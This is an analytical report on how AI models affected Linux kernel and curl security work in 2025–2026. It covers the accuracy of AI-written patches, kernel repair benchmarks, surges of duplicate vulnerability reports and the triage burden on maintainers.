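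The slide gives almost no other details, so the rest is much harder to judge. The targets could be 200 programs or 200 files, and nothing connects them to the Linux kernel. Kroah-Hartman doesn't name the model or say how many findings failed the check. "Verified" might mean that a reproducer caused a crash, that a second model agreed, or that an expert read every report. He also doesn't say whether maintainers have accepted or fixed any of the 108. The $10,000 covers only the model, so the cost of people's time is also unknown.

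The word "critical" needs the most caution because severity ratings can differ widely, as they did for Carlini's kernel bugs. Developers had fixed five of them by the time of the write-up, and InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026) focused its headline on the one in NFS. Red Hat, which sells a widely used version of Linux, rated the NFS bug and one of the two ksmbd bugs low. It rated two others moderate and considered the fifth a stability problem with no security impact.

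Red Hat was rating the five bugs' severity in its own products with their usual settings, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its customers are safe. A company that lets strangers connect to its file servers might reasonably worry more. Even so, Red Hat rated none of the bugs critical, although a specialist had chosen to report them.

Carlini and colleagues found that their contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of 198 reports, but those contractors were working for the company that made the model. The same team scanned the Linux kernel several thousand times and found many faults that an attacker could trigger over a network. The model couldn't turn any of them into a working remote attack, because the kernel has several layers of defence. It did produce working attacks that require an existing account on the machine.

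### Why the reports changed in early 2026

Kroah-Hartman had no firm explanation for the change. The main candidates are stronger models, better agents, more people trying and cheaper runs. The evidence is best for stronger models, because Heelan and Carlini each tried different models on more or less the same task. When Heelan repeated his 3,300-line test with older Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the bug in 3 of 100 runs and Sonnet 3.5 in none, compared with 8 for o3. Carlini found his kernel bugs with Claude Opus 4.6. When he tried Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which were only six to eight months old at the time of the write-up, they could find only a small fraction of the same bugs.

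Better agents were an improvement on the setup in Heelan's test, where o3 couldn't run anything. Bajaj and colleagues found that, for device firmware, simply asking for vulnerabilities worked much worse than a multi-step process that ended with a check. But Carlini's script was only a few lines long, and in *Patch-to-PoC* the choice of tools made little difference to how many bugs the agents reproduced. The written explanation that came with each patch mattered much more.

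The LWN article *A flood of useful security reports* (2026) provides similar evidence. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 found real vulnerabilities with far less supporting software and guidance than the models in Google's 2024 tests had needed. Stronger models seem to have made elaborate agents less necessary.

Many more people were also running these tools, Kroah-Hartman said on theCUBE. A script of a few lines is easy to copy, and publicity probably brought in some of the new users. Fortune (2026) reported on 6 February that Opus 4.6 had identified over 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities, though a commenter on Schneier (2026), *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting Zero-Days*, complained that Anthropic had given details of only three. Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher whose reply Willison (2026) reprinted on 8 February, told doubters not to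 bet against the models. He argued that bug hunting suits them unusually well because it follows patterns, has a huge public record of past examples, and gives quick feedback on whether an attempt has worked. Those advantages existed in 2025 too, so they do more to explain why models are good at this work than to explain the timing.

Cheaper runs are the least supported explanation. The 2026 figures show that a search costs little by a security company's standards, but without comparable figures for 2025 they don't show that the price fell. A stronger model also makes each real bug cheaper to find even if the price per run stays the same, so its effect is hard to separate from that of cheaper runs.

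Set side by side, the dates look like this:

| Date | Models and research | Reports to the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Heelan publishes his o3 test | |
| July 2025 | | Kroah-Hartman sees several false AI reports a week |
| About August 2025 | Anthropic releases Opus 4.1 | |
| About October 2025 | Anthropic releases Sonnet 4.5 | |
| November 2025 | | About one invented report a week, by the count that LWN reprinted, and one real AI find |
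| January 2026 | | Tarreau sees the number of reports start to rise |
| Early February 2026 | Anthropic presents Opus 4.6 and its 500 finds | |
| Late February 2026 | | Kroah-Hartman's "switch" |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | |

Opus 4.6 is the most obvious candidate for the cause of the change that Kroah-Hartman described, because it appeared about three weeks earlier, but it can't explain the rise that Tarreau noticed in January. We also don't know which models people used for most of the reports that reached the security list, and other companies' models were improving too. The model and the publicity arrived in the same week, so even an exact match in dates wouldn't show whether the change came from what Opus 4.6 could do or from more people hearing about it and deciding to try. Mythos Preview came too late to have caused anything that Kroah-Hartman described in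 March.

Models had also been finding real bugs for some time. *KNighter* (2025) used a language model to write static-analysis rules from old patches and found 92 kernel bugs that had gone unnoticed for an average of 4.3 years. Developers confirmed 77 of them, and 16 received CVEs. *LLMs, 0-days, and maybe bears, oh my*, an AI-sceptical blog's post about Anthropic's February announcement, reports that its author had already concluded on a podcast the previous October that language models can find vulnerabilities.

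In 2025, though, good results usually required a research team that could build an analyser, or an expert like Heelan who was willing to read 50 bad reports for each good one. By February 2026, a short script and a subscription could be enough. The change most likely happened because stronger models made bug hunting possible for many more people, and the publicity around Opus 4.6 then encouraged them to try it. The January rise suggests that some had already started with earlier models.

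## How often the AI-written patches were right

The two-thirds figure comes from the experiment in which Kroah-Hartman got 60 problems, each with a fix, from a single crude prompt. According to the Register interview, even the fixes he judged right needed cleaning up, better explanations and some work to integrate them.

Later summaries tend to omit that last point, which makes the patches sound closer to finished than they were. The blog post *Linus Does Not Want Your AI Vibes in security@kernel.org* omits it and calls the result of the experiment neither magic nor junk. The blog AI Beat also omits it, and compares the two-thirds figure with what a junior engineer might manage in an unfamiliar part of the kernel. AI Beat gives no figures for junior engineers, so the comparison is a guess.

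### What "right" meant

"Two-thirds correct" could mean that the bugs were real, that the patches fixed them, that a maintainer could merge the patches as sent, or that the bugs mattered. A patch can easily meet some of these criteria but not others.

A patch can be wrong even when the bug it addresses is real. The imaginary network driver from the previous section uses the result of get_buffer() without checking for a null pointer. A model might add a check that returns an error when the pointer is null. If the driver took a lock a few lines earlier and the new code returns without releasing it, the machine no longer crashes, but the next program that needs the lock waits forever.

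Suppose the model's patch releases the lock before returning. This fixes the bug, but the maintainer may still send the patch back because its explanation rambles or the "Fixes:" tag is missing. The bug may also hardly matter, since it occurs only if the machine runs out of memory at one particular moment.

Kroah-Hartman was assessing whether the patches fixed the bugs. His remarks imply that many more of the patches, close to all 60, pointed to real bugs, since he thought even the wrong ones identified fairly real problems. That would be a remarkable result for a crude prompt, given that Heelan's test and the *TyPatch* rules both produced far more false reports than real finds. Kroah-Hartman's hedge, "relatively real", may explain some of the difference. It could cover careless-looking code that nobody can make fail, which a developer might want to tidy up but a stricter tester would call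 a false positive.

Settling the matter would have taken a lot of work. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (2026) explains why it is hard to turn an AI tool's written claim into a reproducer, a program that triggers the bug. Different bugs need different sequences of requests to the kernel, and often precise timing. Ordinary fuzzers can't work from a written description of a bug, and tools that build attacks need a working crash to start from. Each of the 60 problems might therefore have needed its own reproducer, and Kroah-Hartman didn't mention making any.

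Few if any of the patches could have been merged as sent, given the cleanup they needed. Kroah-Hartman listed two of the usual faults on his August slides. Models "throw changelog text at you", meaning they explain the patch at too much length, and they add too many comments to the code. These faults are easy to correct, but someone has to correct them in every patch.

Patches written by people usually need changes too. *Beyond Crash-to-Patch* (2026) follows kernel fixes through review, where a developer may post several versions before a maintainer accepts or rejects the patch. So needing revision doesn't by itself make AI patches worse than human ones. Showing that they are worse would require comparing how many rounds of review each kind takes, which Kroah-Hartman didn't do.

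Kroah-Hartman didn't say whether the bugs mattered, and he generally avoids the question. In a reply on the kernel's social network, he wrote that whether a bug is exploitable is "impossible to determine" and mostly pointless for the kernel team to worry about. Most of the fixes he was discussing came from static analysis tools, which were finding old, minor faults that appear only if someone "holds it wrong". He still counted them as vulnerabilities. He could therefore have considered 40 of the model's patches right without thinking any of them urgent.

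### What 60 patches can show

Kroah-Hartman didn't name the model, say which code it searched or give the wording of the prompt. A command on his later slides includes the prompt "Fix this code" and an option that lets the agent act without approval. The command seems to match the March experiment, but he doesn't connect the two.

He also didn't explain how he checked the patches. He might have read them, compiled them, run them on a test machine or done all three. An experienced maintainer can spot many bad patches by reading, but can overlook a mistake like the missing lock release in the example above. If he only read the patches, the share of correct ones could well be lower than two-thirds. He is the only person known to have judged them.

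Even with perfect checking, 60 patches give only a rough estimate. If exactly 40 were right, the Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a proportion, shows how rough. With p for the observed share (40/60), n for the number of patches (60) and z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence:

- centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = 0.657
- half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = 0.116

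The interval for the share of the model's patches that are correct therefore runs from about 54 to 77 percent.

Kroah-Hartman gave rounded fractions, so the figure of 40 correct patches is an inference. If "about two-thirds" could mean 37 to 43, the possible range widens to between 49 and 81 percent.

The formula also assumes that the patches were a random sample and that each was right or wrong independently of the others. But they all came from one prompt, and probably from one model and one body of code. If many of them applied the same rule, such as adding a missing null check, they would tend to be right or wrong together. If the 60 patches carried only as much information as 20 independent ones, the interval would be 45 to 83 percent. No formula can correct for the choice of code, because a model that does well on simple drivers may do badly on memory management.

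The experiment is good evidence that a model could write a useful number of correct kernel patches with almost no guidance, but poor evidence for the exact rate. A maintainer can't use it to predict the results for a different model or subsystem.

### The clanker patches

In April 2026 Kroah-Hartman began sending other maintainers patches made with AI help. He kept them in a branch of his kernel code called "clanker", a slang word for a robot. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel's ‘second-in-command’ uses local AI bot to hunt bugs*, he ran a language model on a small desktop computer with an AMD processor, without using a cloud service. The patches list the tool as gregkh_clanker_t1000.

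He started with ksmbd, the file server inside the kernel, because it was easy to test with virtual machines. It's FOSS's *Is a Clanker Being Used to Carry Out AI Fuzzing* describes the three fixes in the first series. In one place, the server did not properly check the length a client gave for a file attribute's name. In another, it could read the third number in a list without checking that the list had three. The last fix was for a memory leak that occurred when the server kept part of a login message in memory after failing to decode the rest.

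These are small mistakes of a familiar kind, but they are in code that handles data from clients the server can't trust. They resemble the "tiny things" he described on theCUBE in March.

Kroah-Hartman told reviewers that the patches had passed his "very limited testing". He wrote "please don't trust them at all" and asked reviewers to check that he wasn't making it all up. By late April, maintainers had merged nearly two dozen of the assisted patches into the mainline kernel, including fixes for sound, graphics and input devices. Rudra (2026) reports in *While Torvalds Makes Peace With AI in Linux* that other developers later sent patches with the same label.

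The merged patches show that the method produced real fixes, because the maintainers of several subsystems accepted them after an explicit warning. That is better evidence of quality than the March experiment, where one man did all the judging. But the success rate is unknown. The two dozen merged patches could be what remained of 30 or of 300, because Kroah-Hartman didn't publish how many problems the tool reported or how many patches he threw away before sending any.

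It also isn't clear that the model wrote the clanker patches. Tom's Hardware describes the tool as a fuzzer and reports that Kroah-Hartman reviews its finds and writes the fixes himself. It's FOSS says only that he "appears" to be doing this. If they are right, these patches mainly test how well a model finds bugs, whereas in March the model had also written the fixes.

Kroah-Hartman was still highly confident in local models. He wrote on his slides for the Fintech Open Source Foundation that open models run locally would find or fix "almost all issues". This can be true even if a third of their patches are wrong, because a model can eventually deal with most existing bugs while also producing many bad patches for someone to discard.

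### Whether the error rate changed

Kroah-Hartman gave several more figures that summer. They look like repeated measurements of the same thing, but he was often counting different things.

| When (2026) | Where | What he counted | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Register interview | Fixes from one experiment | About 1/3 |
| July | Email of 14 July, cited on his slides | Unspecified errors by the "best" models | 1/4 |
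| 26 July | Email to a contributor | Patches that LLMs create | About 1/3 |
| 3 August | Email on the staging directory | "Results" from searches for security issues | At least 1/3 |
| August | Talk, in Samuel's notes | False positives | 1/4 to 1/3 |

The quarter is the hardest figure to interpret, because the slide doesn't show what the models got wrong. They could have been wrong about whether a bug existed, how to fix it, or both. Samuel's notes on the August talk suggest that Kroah-Hartman meant false positives, but a listener's notes can't establish what he meant a month earlier. The slide also covers only the best models, so its error rate should be lower than the average for everything people send him.

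Kroah-Hartman's email of 26 July is the most useful for comparison because he was counting patches, as he had in March. A contributor had sent three fixes for the usbio driver, two for reads or writes outside the proper area of memory and one for a hang. The contributor had used a model to look for variants of an earlier bug, and it found the three problems and wrote the patches and their explanations. The contributor built the code, reviewed the results and chose what to send.

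Kroah-Hartman objected that the model had done all the work. He wrote that, on average, "only 2/3 of the patches they create are proper", and that his first look at the series had given him no reason to change those odds. If each patch has a two-thirds chance of being right, independently of the others, a series of three has a 30 percent chance (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3) of being entirely right. If each patch has a three-quarters chance, that rises to 42 percent. A maintainer who receives such a series therefore has to check every patch.

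So on the one comparison that uses the same unit, the rate did not move between March and July. The contributor had disclosed using Claude Opus 5, a newer model than any available in March, so people were no longer sending only the work of the older models. There are still three reasons to doubt that the rate really stayed level:

- "Proper" may be a stricter test than "right". In the same email, Kroah-Hartman complained about the message's format and about the line that disclosed the AI tool, so he may have been counting faults of presentation. If he was, more of the July patches may have fixed their bugs than two-thirds.
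- The July patches had usually passed through someone's hands first. The usbio contributor chose what was worth sending, whereas in March Kroah-Hartman saw everything the model produced. If contributors remove some bad patches, the models' own success rate was below two-thirds.
- He may simply have been repeating the March figure. He described it as an average of what he saw, but gave no count.

Kroah-Hartman gave the August figure in an email with a new rule that bars most AI-written patches from the staging directory. A reader quoted the email under a post by gregkh (2026), Kroah-Hartman's social-network account. In it, Kroah-Hartman wrote that models had become very good at finding suspected security issues, but that at least a third of their results were "flat out wrong or harmful", even with the best tools.

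"Results" could mean reports, patches or both. "Harmful" suggests that he had patches at least partly in mind, since a bad patch can break a working driver, while a false report wastes time. He was warning newcomers off, which gave him a reason to choose a high figure. His claim also extended to the "next generation" of tools, which he can't have measured. Linux Magazine's *The Linux Kernel Dev Staging Area Now Rejects AI-Generated Patches* reports that he would still take a security fix if the sender had tested it on the actual hardware.

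Nearly all 60 of the March problems were "relatively real", but by August a quarter to a third of the reports were false positives. It is much more likely that Kroah-Hartman was being generous in March, or was working with easier code, than that newer models had become so much worse at finding real bugs.

Kroah-Hartman's figures are also too rough to show whether the error rate changed or stayed the same. The March experiment is compatible with an error rate from 23 to 46 percent, which includes both a quarter and a third. To distinguish between true rates of one-third and one-quarter, he would have needed to check roughly 470 patches at each date, assuming the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

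Greg KH has been more consistent in how he treats AI-written patches than in the numbers he gives. In early July, he argued for keeping the tag that discloses AI help because he wanted to know when to review a patch differently from one written only by a person. He told the usbio contributor not to assume that a model's output is correct, much as he had told reviewers in April not to trust his own patches.

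### Published tests of kernel repair

Researchers have also tested under more controlled conditions how well models fix kernel bugs, mostly using crashes found by Google's syzkaller fuzzer. *KGym* (2024) established the method that later studies followed. Its test system compiles a faulty kernel and runs a reproducer to make it crash. The system then gives the model the crash report, applies the model's patch, recompiles the whole kernel and reruns the reproducer. The patch passes if the kernel no longer crashes.

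In 2024, the best models fixed 2 of 279 bugs (0.72 percent) without help and 15 (5.38 percent) with help, even though the method allowed ten attempts at each bug, according to *kAgent* (2025). *kAgent*, which first appeared under the name CrashFixer, lets a model use the results of running the kernel to guide its repairs. The work needed a lot of computing, as the team ran more than 500,000 experiments in building and patching kernels.

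In November 2025, *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* showed that a simpler method did about as well at much lower cost. Its patches passed for 37.76 to 43.36 percent of the bugs, depending on the model. The combined rate was 68.53 percent, counting a bug as fixed if any of the models fixed it. That is close to Kroah-Hartman's two-thirds, but he seems to have asked one model for one patch, so his result should be compared with the single-model rate of about 40 percent.

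The rise from about 5 to about 40 percent in 16 months is large, even allowing for differences between the tests. Some of it may be due to contamination, which means that the models saw the developers' fixes during training. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) warns that older test sets are vulnerable to this problem. Its remedy is a "live" benchmark that keeps adding new crashes. Contamination could have affected Kroah-Hartman's experiment only if he searched an old version of the code, because newly discovered bugs would not have had published fixes.

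Passing these tests is also weaker evidence that a patch is right than a maintainer's approval. The faulty patch for the imaginary network driver stops the crash, so it might pass if the reproducer ends before anything else needs the lock. A patch that switches off the feature that crashes could also pass. Kroah-Hartman would presumably have called both patches wrong.

*SoK* (September 2026) applies a stricter standard. A patch counted as a repair only if a judge decided that it addressed the same underlying cause as the fix that developers finally merged. The researchers chose 80 crashes for which the developers' own first fix had needed revision, so these bugs were hard even for people who knew the code. They tested 13 arrangements of models and tools, 2 of which told the model where to look, as well as recent coding agents based on Claude Fable 5 and Codex 5.6.

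The researchers put the repair rate at 6 percent, though the rate for the two newest agents may differ. They don't consider it a ceiling on what models can do, and expect that feedback from testing might improve it. One difficulty was finding every place that needed a change. In the 11 setups without directions, 43.5 percent of the patches changed exactly the right set of files, and only 14.1 percent changed exactly the right functions. When the developers' fix covered several files or several functions, no method found the complete set. The models usually left out a necessary change rather than editing irrelevant code.

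Most of the gap between 6 percent and two-thirds comes from differences in the bugs. In March the model fixed bugs that it had found in the code itself, so it started each fix with at least a possible cause. In the benchmarks, a fuzzer found the bugs and the model started from a crash. *Beyond Crash-to-Patch* points out that a crash report shows symptoms, and that the cause may be in a different function. The September test was also limited to bugs that developers had failed to fix properly on their first attempt.

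Kroah-Hartman's figure of two-thirds is therefore believable for the small mistakes he described in March, such as a missing length check, where the fix is within a few lines of the fault. For a bug whose fix must change several functions, a maintainer should expect a much lower rate and should first look for any change the model left out.

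## More reports and more duplicates on the kernel security list

AI tools have made work for kernel developers through correct reports as well as bad patches. By early 2026, the kernel security list was receiving several correct reports every day. The main public count comes from Willy Tarreau's comment of 31 March, which Willison (2026) reprinted.

| Period | Tarreau's estimate | Reports per week |
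|---|---|---|
| About two years earlier | 2 to 3 a week | 2 to 3 |
| The following year | About 10 a week | About 10 |
| From January 2026 | 5 to 10 a day | 35 to 70 |

Tarreau attributed the first increase entirely to AI slop. The second was much larger and raised the rate to between three and a half and seven times its previous level, if the daily figure also holds at weekends. Tuesdays and Fridays seemed the busiest. By the end of March, most of the reports were correct.

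Tarreau hedged these estimates with "probably" and "maybe". His slop count for 2025 is higher than Kroah-Hartman's, which LWN reprinted, perhaps because Kroah-Hartman counted only invented faults and Tarreau included other worthless reports. The increase in 2026 is too big for this difference to matter much.

The kernel's rules also increase the number of reports. According to the Linux kernel documentation, reporters should send a separate message for each affected part of the kernel, even when the bugs are similar. Someone whose script finds the same mistake in ten drivers should therefore send ten reports.

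Most of the bugs sent to the list were still ordinary ones, as Tarreau noted in *Documentation* (2026), a set of changes to the kernel's guides that he proposed on 3 May. His figures therefore don't mean 35 to 70 new security holes a week.

### Why a correct report still takes work

An expert can often reject a plainly false report after reading a few lines, but a correct report has to go through every step of triage. Suppose someone reports that the imaginary camera driver from earlier doesn't check the result of get_buffer(), which lets any user crash the machine.

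1. **Confirm the bug.** A developer checks which kernel versions contain the code, reads it and runs the reproducer, which may require the camera. Kroah-Hartman said in his August talk, according to Samuel, that separating real bugs from false ones takes great skill with the code in question. The team asks for a fix along with the report, partly to filter out the false ones.
2. **Judge whether it is a security bug.** The developer has to work out whether anyone but the administrator can open the camera and make memory run out. Tarreau's guide tells reporters who are unsure to write privately, because the team would rather look at a borderline case than miss a vulnerability. This is a sensible policy, but it brings in more borderline cases.
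3. **Find the maintainer.** If a narrow search with the kernel's script finds nobody, the developer runs a broader one and picks the most specific names. Reporters are supposed to do this themselves, but choosing the recipients is difficult for most first-time reporters.
4. **Check whether someone has already fixed it.** The fix may be in the mainline, in linux-next or in an email from the day before. It may also be hard to recognise, for instance if another developer changed get_buffer() itself and never touched the camera driver.
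5. **Answer the reporter.** The team almost always needs more information than the first message contains, such as the exact configuration or the result of testing a patch. Ignoring people is risky. Christopher Robinson of the OpenSSF warned that researchers whom a project turns away may publish everything and damage its reputation.

Some reporters slow these steps down because they have not read the instructions. According to Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, Tarreau thinks one reason they haven't may be that two other kernel documents gave the security list's address without the rules for using it. Tarreau removed the address from both in November.

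The maintainer who receives a forwarded report has to deal with the bug. In January, before the number of reports had risen far, Tarreau praised maintainers in *Nice post!* (wtarreau, 2026) for always replying quickly and giving even minor reports top priority. This is easy with two or three reports a week across the whole kernel, but with dozens a week, maintainers who do this keep putting off other work for bugs that are mostly not urgent.

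### What the triage costs

Robinson estimated at KubeCon that developers need two to eight hours to triage each security report, according to Open Source For You's *AI-Generated Threats Push Open Source Security To Breaking Point*. Combined with Tarreau's five to ten reports a day, this gives a wide range:

- lowest: 5 reports × 2 hours = 10 hours of work a day
- highest: 10 reports × 8 hours = 80 hours of work a day

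The higher figure is a full day's work for ten people. By the same estimate, two or three reports a week would have taken 4 to 24 hours a week, which one person could have managed.

The time the kernel team actually spends could easily be outside this range. Robinson was talking about open-source projects in general, and the kernel team can deal with many of its reports quickly. Suppose eight reports arrive in one day. Three are duplicates or already fixed and take 15 minutes each, three are ordinary bugs that somebody can redirect in half an hour each, and two might be vulnerabilities and take five hours each. The total is 12¼ hours, compared with 40 if all eight took five hours.

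These times are invented, but they show how much time the team can save by spotting the easy cases early. If the team recognises the three duplicates only after confirming each bug from scratch, at five hours each, the total rises to 26½ hours. That can happen when one person describes a crash and another names a faulty function, because the two messages may share almost no words.

Robinson's estimate also covers only triage, so it leaves out writing, reviewing and backporting the fix (adapting it to older kernels). Bugs that depend on unlucky timing or rare hardware could take days to confirm. The kernel team doesn't seem to have published a record of its hours, so 10 to 80 hours a day is best treated as a rough indication that triage had become more than a part-time job.

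### Why several people report the same bug

Tarreau wrote in March that the list was getting duplicates every day, which had never happened before. Two people would find the same bug using possibly slightly different tools. On 6 May, in an email discussion of his changes to the guides, Tarreau told Torvalds that the number of duplicates had "exploded", with up to three reports of one bug within two days. According to the documentation that Torvalds merged that month, which Slashdot quotes, several researchers regularly find the same bug with AI at about the same time, often on the same day.

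The list's privacy makes this worse because reporters can't see what others have sent, as Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux* explains. They could search a public bug tracker before writing, but with a private list only the team can identify duplicates. Reports of bugs that are already fixed are easier to avoid, because the reporter can check the current source code.

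Kroah-Hartman has an unusual explanation for the duplicates. By Samuel's account of his August talk, he suggested that once one user has found a bug with a public AI service, the service shares the result with others who ask similar questions. He concluded that people should treat anything they tell such a service as public. Samuel's notes are second-hand, but Kroah-Hartman made a similar point on his slides for the Fintech Open Source Foundation, where he wrote, without explaining how, that others will see any bug found with a "network" model.

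This could happen in two obvious ways. A company could train its next model on users' conversations, but that would usually take far too long to produce a duplicate within two days. A service could also store one user's findings and use them to answer someone else. That would be fast enough, but neither Samuel's notes nor the slides contain evidence that any company does it.

A commenter on Samuel's notes proposed a simpler cause, that most people ask the same four or five models much the same things. Language models tend to give typical answers, which means many users get the same one. Torvalds also blames "different people finding the same things with the same tools".

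Heelan's test of o3 shows how easily this can happen without any sharing. The model found the ksmbd bug in 8 of 100 separate runs. Suppose *n* people each run the same test once, with no contact between them. The chance that at least two of them find the bug is

1 − 0.92ⁿ − n × 0.08 × 0.92ⁿ⁻¹

The chance that at least two people find the same bug, with one run each, is 48 percent for 20 people and 92 percent for 50. Heelan had already selected the right 3,300 lines, so a search of the whole kernel would have a much lower chance of success per run. But people searching the kernel do many more runs. Carlini's file-by-file hints were partly meant to keep those runs from finding the same bug repeatedly.

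The use of similar models explains why people find the same bug, but not why they find it on the same day. Many people may start searching at once, for example after the release of a new model or of a fix that suggests where to look for similar mistakes. Reports also bunch together because people who scan the updated code after a bug is fixed won't find it. If developers fix the bug within a week, most of the duplicates arrive within that week. People who are still scanning old code send the reports Torvalds complained about, of bugs that were already fixed.

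A controlled test could decide between the two explanations. A researcher would take an obscure, unpublished kernel bug and run the model 200 times from new accounts, with web search turned off, to measure how often it finds the bug unaided. Suppose it succeeds twice. The researcher would then discuss the bug at length with the same service from another account and repeat the 200 runs. If the model now found the bug 20 times, that would be strong evidence of sharing, while two or three finds would count against it.

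The security team could also learn something from the reports it already has:

- A model running on a computer with no internet connection can't pass anything on. If its users keep finding the same bugs as users of online services, sharing isn't needed to explain the duplicates. Kroah-Hartman runs local models, so he could compare his own finds with the list.
- If many pairs of duplicates came from different companies' models, one company passing findings between its customers could not explain those pairs. This comparison requires reporters to name the model they used.
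- Similar wording proves little, because two people who ask the same model about the same bug will probably get similar text anyway.

Without such tests, the reader's explanation is much more likely, because it relies only on what models have been shown to do, whereas Kroah-Hartman's requires a hidden feature of the services. His practical advice is reasonable under either explanation, because when one person finds a bug with a popular model, someone else is likely to find it soon.

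Torvalds argued in the May discussion that a bug found with ordinary AI tools is "pretty much by definition" not secret, and this argument became the basis of the kernel's new rules for AI-found bugs. Tarreau thought it was "only 99.9% true". In his own experience with the tools, the result depended a lot on how the user worked with them and even more on luck. He thought someone who had guided the model for days might well have a bug that nobody else knew about, but added that most reporters think they have done something exceptional.

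### Whether the kernel could cope

In March Kroah-Hartman said the kernel could handle the reports, according to The Register's *Linux kernel czar says AI bug reports aren't slop anymore* (2026). The kernel has many more maintainers than a project like curl, where false reports had helped end payments for bugs. In mid-May, seven weeks after Kroah-Hartman's comments, Torvalds called the security list "almost entirely unmanageable" in his announcement of the test version 7.1-rc4. He wrote that people were spending all their time forwarding reports or telling senders that the bug "was already fixed a week/month ago". He called this "entirely pointless churn", as TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* reports.

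The two men were describing different parts of the work, so their statements conflict less than they seem to. According to Kroah-Hartman's slides, the kernel had 5,221 developers in 2025, and they can share the work of fixing bugs. But only a small group can read the private list and decide where each report should go. The kernel could therefore have enough people to fix the bugs and still have too few to sort the reports.

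Torvalds didn't think that development was failing. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt for Linux Kernel* reports that later in May he described AI-found bugs as "short-term pain" with long-term benefits, and estimated that the last two releases had contained about 20 percent more changes than usual. Duplicates had also multiplied since March, so the load was lighter when Kroah-Hartman made his assessment.

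His remark looks weaker as a prediction, especially for networking. Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer, wrote "We are completely overwhelmed" when he sent Torvalds the changes for version 7.3, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. Kicinski estimated that AI had driven between a third and a half of the 648 patches for new networking code (roughly 216 to 324), and described these as low-priority fixes, clean-ups or clarifications. The same maintainers have to deal with security reports as well as these patches.

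### Extra people for the security team

Tarreau didn't say how many extra maintainers the team had brought in by the end of March. These maintainers know particular parts of the kernel, so they should make it quicker to confirm bugs and spot old fixes. But most of them have their own code to look after, so bringing them in shifts work onto them as well as adding capacity.

Kroah-Hartman mentions the funding for a full-time developer in one line of his August slides, under the heading "How the kernel security team has adapted". He doesn't name the funder or say whether anyone had started work.

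A developer who needs two to eight hours to triage each report can handle 5 to 20 in a 40-hour week, well short of the 35 to 70 that Tarreau's figures imply. If the developer only identifies duplicates and forwards the other reports, spending half an hour on each, the limit is 80 a week. One developer could therefore take over most of the forwarding that Torvalds complained about, but could not investigate every bug.

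When the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security in March, Kroah-Hartman said that grant funding alone would not solve the problem AI tools were causing for security teams. He emphasized the OpenSSF's staff more, who would help overworked maintainers across many projects sort their reports.

Tarreau's May changes also aimed to reduce the number of messages by no longer asking experienced reporters to copy the security list on everything. This should save the team time, but it makes the list a worse measure of the total number of reports. If traffic on the list has fallen since May, that may be partly because some reports now go straight to the maintainers.

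### How long the increase may last

Tarreau suspected in March that people were reporting bugs faster than developers were writing new ones (quoted by rgmoore, 2026, in *Significant raise of reports*). If so, people are clearing a backlog built up over many years, and the number of reports should eventually fall.

The duplicates give some support to this idea. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same reasoning applies to bugs. If two groups search independently and each find 50 bugs, with 10 in common, the number that such searches can find is about 50 × 50 ÷ 10 = 250. If 25 are in common, it is only about 100. Frequent duplicates therefore suggest that the number of easily found bugs is limited.

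This estimate assumes that every bug is equally easy to find, but models clearly find some much more readily than others, so the true number could be a good deal higher. It also leaves out bugs that today's models miss but a stronger model can find. If Kroah-Hartman is right that services share findings, the searches aren't independent, and their overlap is very weak evidence of how many bugs remain.

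By November there was a first sign of improvement in BPF, a system for running small programs safely inside the kernel. BPF's lead developer, Alexei Starovoitov, had told Torvalds that fixes were arriving faster than new reports. According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026), Torvalds wrote that the tide "may" be starting to turn, but thought that most other areas had not reached that point.

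In the same week, Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel developer at Arm, announced that he would generally review patches only for the code he maintains, because of the volume of AI-generated work. He said such patches had gone from one a week to half of what he saw in review.

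## Whether other open-source projects saw the same change

Kroah-Hartman based his claim about other projects on informal talks with their security teams, so it needs checking against published figures. The file-transfer tool curl has the fullest record. Stenberg, its lead developer, estimates that about 30 billion copies are in use. He has published figures on curl's security reports for years and was one of the loudest critics of AI slop.

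### Curl's reports from 2019 to 2026

Curl's security team, which had seven members in mid-2025, decides whether each report is valid. If the team confirms a vulnerability, it assigns a CVE. If the fault is real but doesn't affect security, the team calls it "just a bug", or "informative" in older counts. It rejects all other reports. Kroah-Hartman included ordinary bugs when he called the kernel's reports real, so the closest match in curl's figures is the total of vulnerabilities and ordinary bugs.

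In April 2025 Stenberg, posting as bagder on the social network Mastodon, gave totals for the first six years of curl's bug bounty, which paid people for finding vulnerabilities. About 35 percent of the 520 reports were real, and the team had marked only 11 as AI slop. By July, according to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), about 20 percent of that year's reports were slop and about 5 percent were genuine vulnerabilities. One report from May 2025 described an attack on a function that curl doesn't contain and included a faked debugger session.

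The low point came around the new year. At FOSDEM, an open-source conference in Brussels, Stenberg said that one report in six used to describe a real security flaw, but now one in 20 or 30 did, according to Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*. In slides from about the same time, Stenberg estimated that 30 to 70 percent of submissions were slop and noted that the exact rate was hard to assess.

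Yet curl was already getting good results from AI. Stenberg told the same audience that AI tools had helped him find more than 100 bugs that other methods had missed. In his *Daniel's week* email of 13 December 2025, he had written that people used AI tools to find all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. Skilled people with specialised analysers were sending good reports, while others were pasting in whatever a chatbot gave them.

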